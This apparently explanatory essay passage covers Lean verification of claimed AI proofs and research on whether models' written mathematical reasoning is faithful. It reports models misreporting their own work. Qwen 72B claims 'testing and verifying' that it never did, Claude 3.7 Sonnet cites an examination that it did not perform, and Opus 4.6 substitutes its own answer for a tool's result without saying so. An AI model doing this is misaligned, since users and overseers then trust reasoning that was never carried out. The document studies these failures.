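A derivation can also stay valid while the answer's dependence on it changes. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports that, on one problem from a standard competition mathematics set, an intervention raised the paper's measure of answer-level unfaithfulness from almost zero to 0.125, while the visible derivation remained valid and had the same number of steps.

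### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics now has a very strong test of validity. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects them.

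In a Lean version of the proof above, line 1 might consist of the claim p(17) = 0 and a short command to evaluate both sides. Lean would then construct the missing calculation. The formal proof would be complete, but because Lean supplied those steps, they would not show how the model got the zero.

The same is true on a much larger scale. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude's help. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only Lean code, which runs to 17 million lines.

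A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had checked four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had reported this.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools confirmed the match.
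4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The last check used a raw export of the proof so that malicious code in the source files couldn't interfere. Checking the proof didn't require knowing who or what had written it, or how.

Lean checks a proof the same way however it was produced, and an accepted proof needn't contain any trace of failed attempts. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* came from months of work by Alpöge with Claude, involving repeated attempts and expert guidance, according to the press round-up by Torres (2026). By contrast, OpenAI obtained most of the 377 results it released in October from a single prompt each.

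The first three checks are needed because Lean establishes only what the code states. Kevin Buzzard proposed the four questions a week earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. He gave a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a statement, though nobody could prove it. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume it. Tao adds in *Palomar* (2026), which announces a registry for Lean proofs, that someone must also make sure a proof doesn't use illegitimate shortcuts, such as assuming extra axioms.

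Before Lean can check a chain of thought, a person or program has to translate the model's sentences into code. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests such translations and calls one faithful if the code expresses the step as written, even if the step is invalid. This is a third meaning of "faithful". A translator might correct a mistake without saying so, in which case Lean would accept the result and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model's own argument was sound.

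### Making a proof readable

The Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis showed that the hypothesis was true before anyone understood the argument. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objected that AI companies put technical validity above accountability, clarity and understanding, and doubted that any mathematician could be certain the proof was correct. The following day's checks answer that doubt about as well as anything could, but they don't address the complaint about understanding.

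Alpöge first said that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), Alpöge later called that number a joke, put the real length at 60,000 pages and expected most of it to be unnecessary. If so, the proof is valid but contains many steps that the result doesn't need, so a reader can't assume a step was important just because it is there.

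AI-written Lean proofs are repetitive in general, too. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measured how much of the repetition in a proof its author had removed, for instance by stating a recurring argument once and referring back to it. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the possible shortening, and other human research code achieves 61%. OpenAI's proofs mostly achieve less than Mathlib's, even when they use none of Lean's automation. The measure covers only repetition, so it can't identify unnecessary steps that occur only once.

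Since October, mathematicians have been shortening another AI proof, OpenAI's proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. These hypothetical zeros of certain functions would have strange consequences for the prime numbers. Quanta Magazine reported on November 5, in its weekly dispatch *Transformation*, that several people had posted ever simpler versions of the proof. Ben Green of the University of Oxford obtained a particularly elegant one through conversations with OpenAI's Astra model. Others then used Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to refine it, and a version by Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, is three pages long.

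Barreto's three pages are more useful than the original for understanding why the theorem is true, but they are a worse record of how OpenAI's model first proved it, because they came from later work by other people and models. The best explanation of a theorem can be quite different from the most accurate history of its discovery. This was already true of human mathematics long before AI, since published proofs normally leave out the dead ends.

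Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who produced one of the other new proofs, told Quanta Magazine about a way to avoid reading AI papers directly. Kerr asks an AI for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details without it, and returns with questions when stuck. The AI's summary might misdescribe how the proof was discovered, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 misdescribed how it did its sum. That hardly matters for Kerr's purpose, because filling in the details tests whether the ideas work.

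### Correct answers with broken steps

A formal proof is at least guaranteed to be valid, but a model's ordinary mathematical writing can contain invalid steps that a correct final answer hides. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in models' solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very hard American mathematics competition for undergraduates.

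The researchers used 215 of the 326 problems in a benchmark, leaving out those with answers that are easy to guess, such as yes or no. They also discarded every solution with a wrong answer, to exclude ordinary mistakes. Language models then split the remaining solutions into steps and marked the ones that the written argument relied on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, including whether it makes an obviously invalid deduction and whether the solution ever acknowledges this. If all eight answers fitted the pattern, the researchers reviewed the solution by hand. They call a confirmed case an "unfaithful illogical shortcut".

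| Model | Correct answers out of 215 | Correct answers with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 114 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek R1, thinking | 172 | 1.2% |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 8.7% |
| QwQ 32B, thinking | 115 | 2.4% |

"Thinking" models, which write a long chain of thought before they reply, did better than the ordinary model from the same developer in all three pairs, but the counts are small. The 18.8% for Claude represents 13 solutions, with a 95% interval from 10% to 29%. The denominators of the two Qwen percentages also appear to be swapped. Arcuschin and colleagues report ten confirmed cases for Qwen 72B and one for QwQ. With the denominators switched back, the rates would be 24% (10 of 41) and 0.9% (1 of 115), and the thinking model's advantage would be much larger.

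One of the Qwen 72B solutions is for the problem of finding the whole number a for which x² − x + a divides x¹³ + x + 90. The solution tries a = 2 and correctly states that both roots of x² − x + 2 must then make the larger polynomial zero. It next states that these roots are "roots of unity", numbers with some positive power equal to 1, which is false because roots of unity have absolute value 1 and these have absolute value √2. The solution then gives the answer 2 with the words "After testing and verifying", but it contains no test.

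The answer is correct, and the missing test is short. If x² − x + 2 = 0, then x² can always be replaced by x − 2, which gives

x³ = −x − 2

x⁶ = 5x + 2

x¹² = 45x − 46

x¹³ = −x − 90

so x¹³ + x + 90 = 0. Qwen might have done something like this silently, but there are easier ways to arrive at 2. At x = 0 and x = 1, the smaller polynomial equals a, and the larger one equals 90 and 92. So a must divide both 90 and 92, which leaves only 1, −1, 2 and −2. Someone who noticed this could guess 2 with a fair chance of being right. Even after the researchers' filter, a correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of hidden calculation than it seems.

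Claude 3.7 Sonnet did something similar when asked for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. It tried a single example for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards.

Arcuschin and colleagues argue that the written steps can't be the model's real reasoning, because the model would then have reached its conclusion through a step that it can itself recognise as illogical. This argument is more convincing for some models than for others. When DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged their own solutions in a separate conversation, they found a clearly illogical step in every confirmed case. Qwen 72B did so in only three of ten. Qwen may have reasoned badly and written that reasoning down, in which case its text would be invalid but fairly faithful, apart from the verification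 it claims to have done. Even for Claude, spotting a mistake later doesn't show that it had a better argument at the time, since it may have guessed and presented the guess as a proof.

The paper's 2026 version tests some other explanations. Models might have seen the solutions in training, so the researchers tried problems from the December 2024 competition, which took place after Claude's training data ended. Manual review confirmed 14 of the 17 solutions that the automatic judge flagged as containing shortcuts. When models solved the affected problems again, 65% of the new solutions contained a shortcut, so the shortcuts weren't accidents. Replacing the judge with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the verdict on fewer than 2% of steps, and thinking models kept their advantage.

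The six models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates don't apply to current ones. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also finds that models give correct answers more often than sound reasoning, but this gap is smaller for the largest and best models. By contrast, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2023) found that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning. These findings can both be true, because a stronger model may write better proofs even though its answers may depend on them less. The 2026 comparison is about the quality of the written proof, while much of the earlier work was about whether the answer depends on the text.

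### Interface, working state or necessary step

Researchers disagree about what findings like these show about written reasoning. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, holds that a model reasons mainly in its internal states and that the text is only a "partial interface" to them. Wang compares this view with the alternatives that the reasoning takes place mainly in the written text, or that the benefit comes from the additional sequential computation, whatever form it takes. Wang considers the internal-state view the best default, though not right for every task, and would give it up if changes to the text repeatedly proved more effective than comparable changes to internal states.

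Arithmetic done without written steps supports this view. Opus 4.5 gets from 21 to 42 to 49 internally, and changing the 21 changes the answer. But when a model writes its steps, the text matters more than "partial interface" suggests. Wang's test is to keep the amount of computation fixed, change the content of a step, and see whether the answer changes to match. Replacing a written 42 with 43 meets these conditions because the chain stays the same length. Kudo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's answer followed the supplied chain. So the model adds 4 and 17 internally, but the next step then gets the 21 at least partly from the written text.

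Wang also cites gains from filler tokens as evidence that only extra sequential computation matters. These gains are a poor test of that claim because filler adds no serial depth in an ordinary transformer. Written steps add depth only through the results they contain, so for arithmetic, the content of the text and the extra sequential computation aren't really rival explanations.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe the text as the working state of a computation, comparable to the numbers a program keeps in memory. They ask readers to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval one can read the board, think, and add one word. What ends up on the board is whatever helps to continue. It needn't include every calculation, and it needn't mean to an onlooker what it means to the writer. In symbols,

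S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_k is the text after k steps, M is the model and ⊕ means adding its output to the end.

Their main example replaces the language model with a simple program for the Catalan numbers, which count things like the ways to arrange pairs of brackets. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, the program multiplies the list by its own reverse, entry by entry, and adds the products:

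1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42

The program needs the earlier numbers and writes them all down, but "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" doesn't explain 42, because it leaves out the products and the rule. The list also doesn't determine the method. Another program could get 42 by multiplying 14 by 3, because each Catalan number is a simple multiple of the one before. And a program that computed two numbers at a time and wrote down only the second of each pair would leave just 1, 5 and 42.

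The example also suggests that we can learn more from a working state by changing it. We can't tell the methods apart from the list alone, but if someone changes the 5 in the list to a 6, the first program will output 14 + 6 + 4 + 6 + 14 = 44, while the one that multiplies by 3 will still output 42.

Levy and colleagues also warn that a model might write in a private code. For example, a program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52 but subtract 10 from each number before using it. Readers can partly check for this in arithmetic. The equations in "4 + 17 = 21, 21 × 2 = 42, 42 + 7 = 49" are all true as ordinary arithmetic, and a private code would be very unlikely to produce true equations by accident. Readers can't check a sentence like "I need to reconsider this approach" in the same way.

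Arithmetic done without written steps supports Levy and colleagues' point that a state can be incomplete. A row of dots has no content, yet DeepSeek V3 can hold intermediate values in its internal states at those positions. Levy and colleagues are right that a model could recompute those internal states from the tokens, so the tokens are in that sense the only lasting record, but a person reading them sees only dots. The researchers go too far in treating it as established that reasoning tokens aren't a faithful explanation, because a written 21 can be both working state and an accurate report of an intermediate value.

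In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues argued, more optimistically, that a model has to put some of its work into the text when a task is too hard to do without written steps, so a reader can find that work there. When the model can do the task without them, the text may be a justification written for a result it already had. Wang accepts this argument for tasks that do require written intermediate steps, and regards it as the strongest case for taking the text seriously.

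This holds for arithmetic up to a point. Opus 4.5 solved about twice as many competition problems with written reasoning as without it, so the writing was needed for many of them, though it wasn't needed to evaluate (4 + 17) * 2 + 7. Even when a model needs some written steps, it may not need all of them. It may have to write down ten intermediate results of a long calculation and still evaluate a polynomial internally in between, as in line 1 of the proof about 17. The argument also fails if the prompt supplies an answer, as it did for Haiku's cosine.

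So the argument from necessity applies best to individual steps. If a later line needs a value that the model wasn't given and can't compute internally, the text should include the work that produced that value.

### What does a missing step mean?

If a model leaves out a step it can easily do silently, the gap is weak evidence of concealment. The model didn't need to write the step, just as a mathematician doesn't need to write out 2 × 17 − 21. The 2023 study found that reasoning was less faithful on easier addition problems, as one would expect if models write steps for easy sums without relying on them.

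Whether a step is easy depends on the model, and a user can test this. For line 1, the user could ask the model for p(17) with no written working, and repeat this with other coefficients and other values of x. If the model is nearly always right, it could have evaluated the polynomial silently, and the gap needs no special explanation. If it is usually wrong, the zero probably came from somewhere else. The user could also change 391 to 374, which makes p(17) equal 17 instead of 0, and ask again for a proof that 17 is a solution. A model that still wrote "p(17) = 0" would be taking the zero from the question instead of calculating it from the polynomial.

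A reader should check any hard step that a written solution leaves out. Qwen's "After testing and verifying" stands in for at least four dependent calculations with polynomials, and nothing in the text shows that it did any of them. The reader should first do the test, which settles whether the answer is right. If it also matters how the model got there, the reader should then look for another source of the answer, such as a hint in the prompt, a published solution or a short list of candidates. Asking the model to fill in the gap helps the reader judge whether the argument is valid, because the new steps can be checked. They are poor evidence of how the model reached its original answer, since it may be working them out for the first time.

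A missing step doesn't show that the model intended to hide anything. Arcuschin and colleagues note that common training methods reward correct final answers, but not correct intermediate steps or openly admitting gaps. A model that presents unjustified steps in a proof as if they were justified may just be doing what training rewarded.

Even an easy step can matter if it overrides the source that the reader believes the answer came from. Claude Opus 4.6 reported its own answer, 491, instead of the tool's 492. The user had asked for a result from running code, so the problem was that the model didn't mention the conflict, rather than that it didn't write out the sum.

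Which steps count as hard also changes as models get better at answering without written steps. A gap that would have been suspicious in a solution from 2025 may now be an ordinary silent calculation, so a reader can no longer infer that the model must have taken the value from somewhere else. For the same reason, a written step that a model once needed to reach the answer may now be there only for the reader.
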